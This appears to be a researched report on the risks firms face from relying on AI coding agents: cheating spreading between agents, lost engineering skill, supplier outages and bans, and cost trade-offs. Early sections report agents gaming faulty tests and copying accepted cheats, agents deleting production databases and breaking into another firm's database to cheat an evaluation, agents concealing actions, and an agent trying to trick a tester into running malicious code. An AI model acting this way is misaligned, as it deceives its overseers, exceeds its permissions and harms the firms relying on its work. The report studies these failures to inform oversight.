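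| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

A single example still had a large effect on all three models. It may have acted as permission, as a demonstration of how to cheat, or both. The label mattered, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But rejecting cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too.

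Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated from the start. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In the networks, they limited cheating to 12% after three rounds. In teams where a cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

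The habit did not always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task had a faulty test, which is less common in real projects. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Other Anthropic models may behave differently. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

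### Why losses can grow faster than the number of agents

When agents copy each other's shortcuts, the number of shortcuts can grow faster than the number of agents, because a larger team has more agents that might start a shortcut and more that might copy it. If agents cheated independently, a firm with ten times as many agents would expect only ten times as many shortcuts.

Suppose each agent starts a shortcut of its own once every 1,000 days, every agent can see all the accepted code, and half of the agents that see a shortcut copy it once. The table shows what a firm should expect over 100 days under these illustrative assumptions.

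| | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that agents start themselves | 1 | 10 |
| Copies of each | 4.5 | 49.5 |
| Total shortcuts | 5.5 | 505 |

With ten times as many agents, the firm has about 92 times as many shortcuts. Half is a high rate of copying for a real firm, where agents work on different tasks and often could not use each other's shortcuts. If only one in 20 agents copied each shortcut, the total would still rise 41 times, from 1.45 to 59.5. If each shortcut costs the same to repair, losses grow by the same factor.

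The growth depends on what the agents can see. If the 100 agents worked in ten groups of ten, and each agent could see only its own group, the firm would expect 55 shortcuts instead of 505. Growth also slows once most agents are copying, and in Vaid's experiments some models copied much less than others.

Repair costs may rise faster than the number of shortcuts. Fifty pieces of code that rely on the same false assumption can fail on the same day, when the firm has enough staff to fix only a few. Searching for copies of the first piece that failed may miss the others if each agent wrote its own version, as every agent that cheated did in Vaid's first experiment.

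### Which behaviours have caused losses

The clearest cases of harm to firms come from agents acting beyond their permissions. Such actions left PocketOS's customers without their bookings for a weekend and Lemkin briefly without his database. They have also harmed a company that was not using the agent. Zhang notes that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the production database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

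Misreporting occurs in ordinary use, as at Replit, but none of these accounts traces a firm's loss to a false report alone. Misreporting tends to accompany other misbehaviour and make the damage harder to repair. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, some from METR's tests and the rest mostly from real use. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it.

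Agents game tests in ordinary use too, but the resulting losses are harder to find. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about agents, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 622 as destructive actions, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests, and it rated 121 of all the complaints as severe. People complain about what they notice, and a missing database is hard to overlook. Code that games a test looks like a success until it fails in use, and its owner may then record the failure as an ordinary bug. The shortage of documented losses is therefore weak evidence that gaming tests costs companies little.

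Persuasion by AI agents has so far appeared only in tests, and none of the documented losses at firms began with it. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an agent in a UK government evaluation tried to trick a person into running malicious code. A firm might struggle to recognise a loss that began with persuasion, because its records would show only that an employee had approved the action.

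## How teams lose the knowledge needed to take over

An employee who approves an agent's action or repairs its mistake has to understand the system well enough to judge what the agent did. People build much of that understanding by writing and fixing the code themselves, so a firm may gradually lose it by handing this work to agents.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not automate, and they must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

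Running the plant by hand used to prepare operators to take over. People recall knowledge they use often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the result, so an experienced operator who has only watched a machine for years may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Something is probably wrong with the plant by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

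Bainbridge also warned that although the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, their successors would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on training.

She accepted that a plant can simply shut down automatically if doing so is cheap and easy. The nearest equivalent in software is a rollback, which can end an incident before anyone understands the fault. Her argument matters most when a rollback fails, as in Microsoft's November outage, where the faulty change was months old.

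### A night-time outage at the online shop

Suppose payments at the online shop start failing at 3 a.m. Agents wrote the payment code, and nobody on the team has read most of it. An AI system that handles routine incidents tries a restart and a rollback, then alerts the engineer on call.

1. The engineer has to find out what changed recently and what the AI has already tried. Someone who had worked on payments all week would know part of this.
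2. The engineer then needs a list of possible causes. The code's author might remember that each payment waits for a stock check and suspect the warehouse system. This engineer has to discover the connection.
3. Testing each possible cause takes debugging skill, which fades without practice.
4. The repair must not make things worse. Retrying failed payments could charge some customers twice, much as Knight Capital's attempted fix increased its losses.
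5. If the engineer is stuck, the next step is to phone a more experienced colleague, if the firm still has one.

The engineer may suffer from three separate losses, which differ in how a firm can make them good.

| Loss | Effect during the outage | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | The engineer is out of practice at debugging | Practice, or hiring a skilled engineer |
| Knowledge of this system | Nobody knows that payments depend on the stock check | Time spent studying the system, even for a skilled new hire |
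| Supply of senior engineers | There is no experienced colleague to phone | Years of training beginners |

### Experiments on individual skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them. None of the 52 participants had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, though most had at least four years' experience as developers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio, and a randomly chosen half were allowed to use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

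The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught people how the library works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

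Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How developers used the AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
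| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two highest-scoring groups let the AI write their code, so delegating the writing may do little harm if the developer then works to understand the result. But these groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

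The experiment measured how well people learned something new in about an hour, not whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. It also used GPT-4o, an old model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect because they require less of the user.

The evidence on existing skills comes mainly from other professions and is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study of doctors whose detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI to help find growths. It also cites a three-month experiment in which senior patent lawyers who had worked with AI later outperformed a control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their results were more often either good or poor.

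Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and inferred AI use from habits such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear link between these signs and improvement among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that those users practised with AI, while many of the others used it in place of practice.

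### Knowledge of a particular system

Even a highly skilled engineer has to learn how a firm's own code works. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and developers to write one short program by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a third that the participants had never seen.

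| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

With AI, participants wrote the program ten minutes faster on average and needed only 30 seconds more to search it for errors, but they missed 20% of the errors, compared with 11.5% without it. They searched the code soon after writing it, when they could still remember parts of it. The shop's engineer is closer to the last column, as is anyone who inherits code from a colleague who has left.

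Agents may weaken understanding further. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students who used the agent built better games in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When both groups then extended their games without the agent, the students who had used it did only slightly better, despite starting from better code.

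Other studies found less difference. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 participants understood code about equally well with and without AI. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found no loss of understanding when programmers used GitHub's Copilot assistant to change existing code. Copilot helped them make the changes but did not reliably improve their understanding of the code.

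*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports the most important contrary result. In its experiment with 151 participants, almost all of them professional developers, some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI, and others then extended their code without AI. The second group found AI-assisted code neither systematically easier nor harder to work with, which suggests that a newcomer can learn it as easily as code written without AI. But the firm may be left without an author to ask about the code. The result may also not apply to code that agents wrote with little human direction, because developers led the work in this experiment.

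According to *Un an après avoir décidé de générer 100 % de son code* ("A year after deciding to generate 100% of its code"), an anonymous account of an extreme case, managers at an unnamed company ordered staff to have agents write all its code, without human review. Output reached a record high, but a year later nobody could explain how most of the code worked, and the agents could not make sense of it either. Outsiders cannot verify the account, and it does not show how common such cases are.

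### When AI handles the routine incidents

Engineers also learn about a system by repairing it. Great Circle (2026), an incident-management consultancy, argues that they become less familiar with their systems when AI does the repairs. They lose recent knowledge before they lose debugging skill. An engineer who fixed a service last week might notice something odd today that one who has not touched it for months would miss.

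InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports a similar argument from a discussion involving Uptime Labs, Chime and Rootly. If AI takes 45 of the 50 incidents an engineer used to handle each year, the engineer gets a tenth of the practice, and the five that remain are probably the hardest. The engineer also joins each one after the AI has done the early investigation.

Some engineers reject the comparison with pilots and plant operators because software engineers usually built the system they are repairing. This is a good objection if a team uses AI only for assistance, but a weak one if agents write the code. Others argue that searching logs teaches people little and that the real skill is forming and testing explanations. They think AI could turn routine incidents into training cases that teach this skill better than the work itself. That is plausible, but the firm would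 have to pay for the training time, which may be hard to justify after cutting staff to save money.

An incident may reach a person for reasons other than difficulty. The AI may lack access to the faulty system, or it may have closed the incident after a wrong diagnosis. People may therefore still need to take over some incidents, even if they couldn't resolve the ones that are too hard for AI, however much they practised.

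### The supply of senior engineers

Today's senior engineers learned by doing the simple tasks that firms now give to AI agents. Entry-level hiring at large technology companies has fallen by roughly 65% since 2019, so fewer people are starting to learn this way.

Cutting junior hiring takes years to reduce the number of senior engineers. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior engineers, and each year 50 leave and are replaced by 50 juniors who have reached seven years of experience. If the industry cuts its intake of juniors by 65%, the number of senior engineers stays at 1,000 for seven years and then falls by about 32 a year. If the industry restored its intake when the decline began, the number would keep falling for another seven years.

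The beginners who do get a place may be harder to train. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors in open-source projects. They read discussions on the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. Mentors used to judge newcomers' understanding by the code they submitted, but working code is much weaker evidence now that AI can write it. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the person could not use git. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer.

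Checking what newcomers understand takes time that mentors would otherwise spend teaching, and one organisation left the programme because it could no longer manage the work. Mentors also said that AI helped newcomers get started. The researchers interviewed no newcomers, so their evidence on learning is second-hand. They found that a rule requiring contributors to explain their code is easier to enforce than a ban on AI, and asking for the explanation is also a way of teaching.

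### Asking AI to explain the code

A firm could accept these losses if AI can explain any piece of code on demand. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what new work AI had made possible, and 36.9% described tasks they could not have managed without it. In the experiment in *ChatGPT* (2026), ten developers tried to change unfamiliar code, and three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. The survey relies on developers' own impressions and the experiment is very small, but the benefit is believable. A bank whose original programmers retired long ago has already lost their knowledge, and AI can recover some of it.

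In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that engineers must understand a system to fix it when AI fails, but he makes exceptions for prototypes, personal tools and throwaway scripts.

AI can also give a wrong explanation. According to daily.dev, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, has said Claude is good at searching logs but confuses correlation with causation. In one incident, it mistook a broken cache (a store of reusable results) for a shortage of capacity. He also said it lacks the history of long-running systems. Code often doesn't include the team's reasons for building a program the way it did.

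InfoQ cites research in which people did much better with a correct AI diagnosis than without AI, but worse with an incorrect one. J. Paul Reed warns in his talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2* that relying too heavily on AI can double recovery times. In a hypothetical example, an engineer who knows the system might need 60 minutes to fix a fault alone, 20 with a correct AI diagnosis, and 120 with a wrong one that wastes an hour.

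**expected repair time = chance of a correct diagnosis × 20 + chance of a wrong one × 120**

If the AI is right on 90% of routine faults, the average repair takes 30 minutes, compared with 60 minutes without it. If it is right on only 40% of unusual faults, the average repair takes 80 minutes, and the engineer would be faster alone. At 60% accuracy, the average repair takes the same time with or without the AI.

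The less a team knows about its system, the more reason it has to rely on an AI, even one that is usually wrong. An engineer who doesn't know the system might need four hours to solve a problem without the AI, or five after trying a wrong diagnosis from it. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, trying its answer first still reduces the average from 240 minutes to 188.

The risk is greater when the AI caused the fault. If it wrote code based on a wrong assumption about the payment system, its explanation of that code may repeat the error. Replit's agent, for example, gave Jason Lemkin incorrect advice about recovering the database it had deleted.

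The AI may also be unavailable. Evidence from past interruptions is fairly reassuring, but it doesn't show how the shop's engineer would cope at 3 a.m. with payment code that no colleague has read. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant was down, still handled chats faster than they had before they first used it. *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, which found that less experienced programmers on GitHub worked faster without the tool, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks. However, the call-centre staff had kept talking to customers themselves, and the Italian programmers had lost access to an early chatbot, not to an agent that wrote most of their code.

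## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

Many firms rent their coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or from a company that resells their models. Even a firm whose engineers have stayed in practice can lose its agents for reasons it does not control. The supplier's service may go down, or the supplier may retire or change a model. A government may order the supplier to cut customers off, two companies may have a contract dispute, or attackers may take over the tool. Each of these happened in 2026.

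### Outages

Outages are the most frequent kind of interruption and usually the shortest. The table lists four at Anthropic. Warren (2026) reported the first in *Claude Code was down, forcing developers to take a long coffee break*. Anthropic reported the other three in *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026), *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) and *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026).

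| Date in 2026 | Duration | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | About 20 minutes | Claude Code returned errors, and requests to all Claude models failed more often |
| 25 February | Up to 2 hours 24 minutes | Errors in Claude Code and the developer console |
| 25 February, later | 22 minutes | Errors in Claude Code and the API |
| 28 April | 1 hour 18 minutes | API errors, and problems logging in to Claude Code |

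All four fell on weekdays, and the three with published times fell within office hours on the US East Coast. *Claude Outage History*, by the monitoring service StatusGator, gives a much higher count of 112 Claude outages from January to early July, or more than four a week. That count includes minor faults, such as one in which Claude ran poorly for about ten hours.

Four Claude models failed at once in a later outage, according to Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API*. Switching between those models would not have helped. Developers who had built Claude into live products reported failed requests, and one user said agents running tasks in a loop were probably getting stuck. These are all Anthropic outages, so they don't show whether OpenAI or Google is more reliable.

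A short outage costs little if only developers are waiting. At a firm with 50 developers who each cost $100 an hour, the April outage would have cost $6,500 if all work had stopped, and less if the developers had spent the time reviewing code.

A Claude outage matters more if the firm's own systems fail at the same time. If each of the 112 outages StatusGator recorded had made Claude unusable for an hour, Claude would have been unusable about 2.6% of the time. A firm with ten serious incidents a year would then have to handle one without Claude about every four years. The two failures would coincide more often if they shared a cause, such as a fault at a cloud provider that both the firm and Anthropic use.

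### Changed models and contract disputes

Suppliers also retire old models. Anthropic was due to stop accepting requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026. Claude Marketplaces (2026) warned that programs still set to use those models would get errors and would not be switched automatically to a newer one.

Developers can miss a change in a model's behaviour because the agent keeps working, whereas they notice an error at once. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had, without telling users, limited what its newest model would do. It reversed course after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A firm whose agents did worse on some tasks might have blamed its own instructions.

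A firm can also lose access to a model because of a dispute between other companies. After SpaceX bought Cursor, the code editor that PocketOS used, OpenAI decided to end Cursor's direct access to OpenAI models on 12 November 2026. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's fear that SpaceX might train its own rival model, Grok, on the output of OpenAI's models. Nobody had accused Cursor of misuse. Cursor's customers could still use supported OpenAI models by opening their own accounts with OpenAI, and they had at least ten weeks to do so. Earlier, when OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude.

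### The withdrawal of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government directive barring it from giving either model to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off access to both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

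Customers had no warning before the government acted, which it did after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Programs that called Fable 5 kept getting errors even when they retried, according to the developer guide *Claude Fable 5 Went Offline in 72 Hours*. It recommended replacing the model's name in the code with that of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover. *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a developer's account of making this change, reported that no projects stalled. The account is a little unreliable because it describes six days of using Fable 5, which had been out for only three.

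The main loss for these customers was quality. According to Vibe Coding Weekly, Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of coding ability, while Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. On similar tasks, a team that fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would see failures rise from about 20 to 31 per 100, and a team that moved to GPT-5.5 would see them rise to about 41.

The withdrawal was a mild test of dependence, because nobody had used Fable 5 for more than three days. A team that had used Opus 4.8 on Monday was using it again by the weekend. The loss would have been far greater if the order had covered every Claude model, or if it had come a year later, after firms had cut staff to match what Fable 5 could do. Mythos 5's users probably lost more, since Anthropic considers it better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities. Some US organisations regained access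 to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer. AWS was still working to restore it when Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) appeared.

The service also came back with a new filter from Anthropic, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but stopped more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocked a request, Fable 5 users would get a notice and Opus 4.8 would answer instead. A team paying for Fable 5 could therefore have part of its work done by a weaker model.

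### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has lasted much longer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Two days later, a Pentagon memo gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and applied the ban to contractors' defence work.

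These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also reports that many contractors that had built Claude into government work looked for ways to stop relying on it. One Anthropic partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, although the FDA is not part of the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

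Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products. The members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. This is a particular problem for firms that use coding agents. A contractor can cancel its subscription in a day, but it can't remove all of the agent's code without first identifying it.

The Pentagon had trouble complying with its own order. Its developers had used Claude Code widely, and some staff deliberately delayed replacing Claude, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Others went back to searching data by hand in Excel. The contractor Palantir had used Claude Code to build parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting software, and would have to rebuild them. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement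 system could take 12 to 18 months, at least twice as long as the Pentagon had allowed.

Contractors still do not know where they stand, because Hegseth acted under two laws and the courts have disagreed:

- **26 March.** The district court in California suspended the government's measures while it heard the case. The government conceded that the designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude in their commercial work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.
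- **27 August.** The same court ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.
- **25 September.** A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The August ruling remained in effect, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) noted.
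- **13 October.** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote in November that the court would probably agree.

After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

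The ruling could also affect other suppliers. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk because of what it does, even without hostile intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that this treats ordinary licence terms like sabotage. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in a narrow reading, but the dissenting judge raised a similar objection. If the ruling stands, a contractor could lose any AI supplier that insists on limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

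### When many firms use the same model

When many firms depend on one model, they can all lose access to it on the same day. Suppose 1,000 firms each lose access to their AI on one day in 100. The table compares firms whose outages are independent with firms that share a single model.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms affected per day | 10 | 10 |
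| Firms affected on a typical day | About 10 | None |
| Firms affected on the worst day in 100 | About 18 | 1,000 |

Each firm loses its AI equally often in both cases, but when the shared model fails, firms will struggle to find help because all 1,000 would be calling freelance developers at once. Rival AI suppliers might not be able to meet the extra demand either. If a supplier with half the market failed and all its customers moved elsewhere, the remaining suppliers would have to handle twice their usual load.

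Contracts with two suppliers also give less protection if a government restricts both. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Briefly at the end of that month, most customers could not use the newest model from either OpenAI or Anthropic, though both companies' older models still worked.

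Firms that use the same model may also share its flaws, much as the programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment failed together. If a popular model tends to make the same security mistake, attackers who find it in one firm's code can look for it in the code of thousands of other firms.

### A hijacked tool at Binance

Attackers who take control of an AI tool inside a firm can use the tool's access tokens, and the firm's logs may show only activity by a trusted program. They could gain control by stealing the login of an employee who controls the tool, tampering with an update, or planting instructions in text the tool reads.

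In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

How much the tool mattered is disputed. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued that Binance's AI tool was the only new element in the attack and that the other steps needed no AI, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). Attackers who had spent months on deception might well have found another way in, but the tool could have made the theft larger or faster, depending on what it could access. To attribute any share of the $6.3 billion to the tool, Binance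 would have to show which steps the thieves could not have taken without it.

The tool was Binance's own, so the theft was not a failure of a supplier's product. The hijacking of a major supplier's tool could be worse, because the attackers might reach many customers through it.

### How well fallbacks work

A fallback that works in one kind of interruption may be useless in another.

| Fallback | Supplier has an outage | Supplier withdraws one model | Government bars the supplier |
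|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Often fails too | Works | Fails |
| Same model through another cloud provider | Sometimes works | Fails | Fails |
| Rival supplier's model | Works if it has capacity | Works | Works unless the order covers both |
| Downloaded model on the firm's own servers | Works | Works | Works if its developer is not also barred |

Nobody can switch off a downloaded model remotely, but it will probably do worse work than a leading hosted model. Amazon released Ergo, a downloadable model, on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If a firm's work resembled the test, switching from Opus 5.5 to Ergo would raise its failures from 15 to 35 per 100 tasks.

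If the firm's agents attempt 1,000 tasks a month and a developer needs four hours to fix each failure, developers would spend 600 hours a month on repairs with Opus 5.5 and 1,400 with Ergo. The extra 800 hours are full-time work for five people. A firm that has replaced most of its developers might not have five left who know the code.

That estimate assumes somebody notices every failure. If reviewers miss one in 20, the faults that reach production would rise from seven or eight a month to 17 or 18. The firm could limit the damage by giving Ergo only simple tasks and postponing the rest. In an outage of an hour or two, the firm would usually do better to wait, because switching could easily take longer than the outage. Switching to Ergo makes more sense for an interruption like June's, provided the firm already runs it on servers with enough capacity.

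### What else ties a firm to its supplier

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another was simple. Replacing the work that firms have built around the model takes longer.

Much of this work consists of prompts, the written instructions for an agent. Developers adjust them to suit a particular model, and another model may respond differently to the same words. The firm also has to reconnect the agent to its codebase, tests and release software, and check what each new access token permits. Some Pentagon developers expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Suppliers are increasing this dependence by designing models and coding tools together. IDC expects this to produce better tools, but a firm that chooses one may have to replace the tool and the model at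 the same time.

Data rules can prevent a company from switching to another AI model even when the switch is technically easy. When Fable 5 became available in GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic kept users' prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days to check for misuse, which it did not do for its other models there, according to GitHub (2026). Copilot's business customers could not use Fable 5 until an administrator turned it on. A bank that forbids outside companies to store its code would have to change its policy or choose another model. If it waits to decide until its usual supplier fails, approval may take longer than the outage, so the decision belongs in its exit plan.

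Staff also learn which requests a model handles badly and which of its answers need a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, worries that staff may trust a new model too much in the first weeks after a switch. Reviewers could keep checking for Claude's usual errors while the replacement makes different ones. A weaker fallback would then make more errors just when the team is worst at spotting them.

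## What replacing developers saves and what it can cost

A firm that cuts developers saves their wages but takes on other costs. It pays an AI supplier, spends more on review and repair, runs a greater risk of expensive incidents, and may have to hire people back. Its yearly saving is:

**net saving = wages saved − model usage bill − extra review and repair − expected incident losses − expected cost of rehiring**

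The model usage bill is what the firm pays its AI supplier, usually by the amount of text its models read and write.

### Cutting ten engineers to five

Suppose a firm employs ten engineers who each cost $250,000 a year, and it keeps five. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Wages saved | $1,250,000 |
| Model usage bill | −$300,000 |
| Extra review and repair | −$250,000 |
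| Saving before incidents and rehiring | $700,000 |

If the cut also makes a $5 million incident possible, a 14% chance of it each year would cancel the saving, because the expected loss would be $700,000 a year.

A team of ten can also cause a $5 million incident, so only the increase in the chance of one counts against the savings from the cut. If that chance rose from 2% to 6% a year, the expected annual loss would rise by $200,000, and the firm would still be $500,000 a year ahead on average. It would save $700,000 in most years but lose $4.3 million in a year with an incident. At 6% a year, it would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one incident in five years, and it would need more than seven years of savings to pay for one.

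The next table shows how the result changes if some costs double.

| Change | Saving before incidents and rehiring | Added yearly chance of a $5 million incident that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700,000 | 14% |
| AI prices double | $400,000 | 8% |
| Review and repair costs double | $450,000 | 9% |
| Both double | $150,000 | 3% |

A price rise alone would erase the saving only if AI prices more than tripled. Repair costs are at least as hard to predict as AI prices. At Meta, the time staff spent on incidents rose by 70% in a year.

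The calculation assumes that five engineers with agents can do everything the ten did. The firm could instead keep all ten and give them agents too. It would pay $1.25 million more in wages, plus a larger AI bill, and might get twice the output. That is the better choice if the firm has enough valuable work waiting.

### What GitHub and Bun paid for their rewrites

Developers used to consider rewriting a large, working program a classic mistake because it could take years and give customers nothing new. Two rewrites in 2026 are the strongest evidence that agents can do such work cheaply.

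GitHub moved the Copilot runtime, the software that runs its Copilot agents, from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite this size was not affordable before agents. The work produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, and Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The AI bill was about $120,000, on top of roughly three weeks of Toub's own time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

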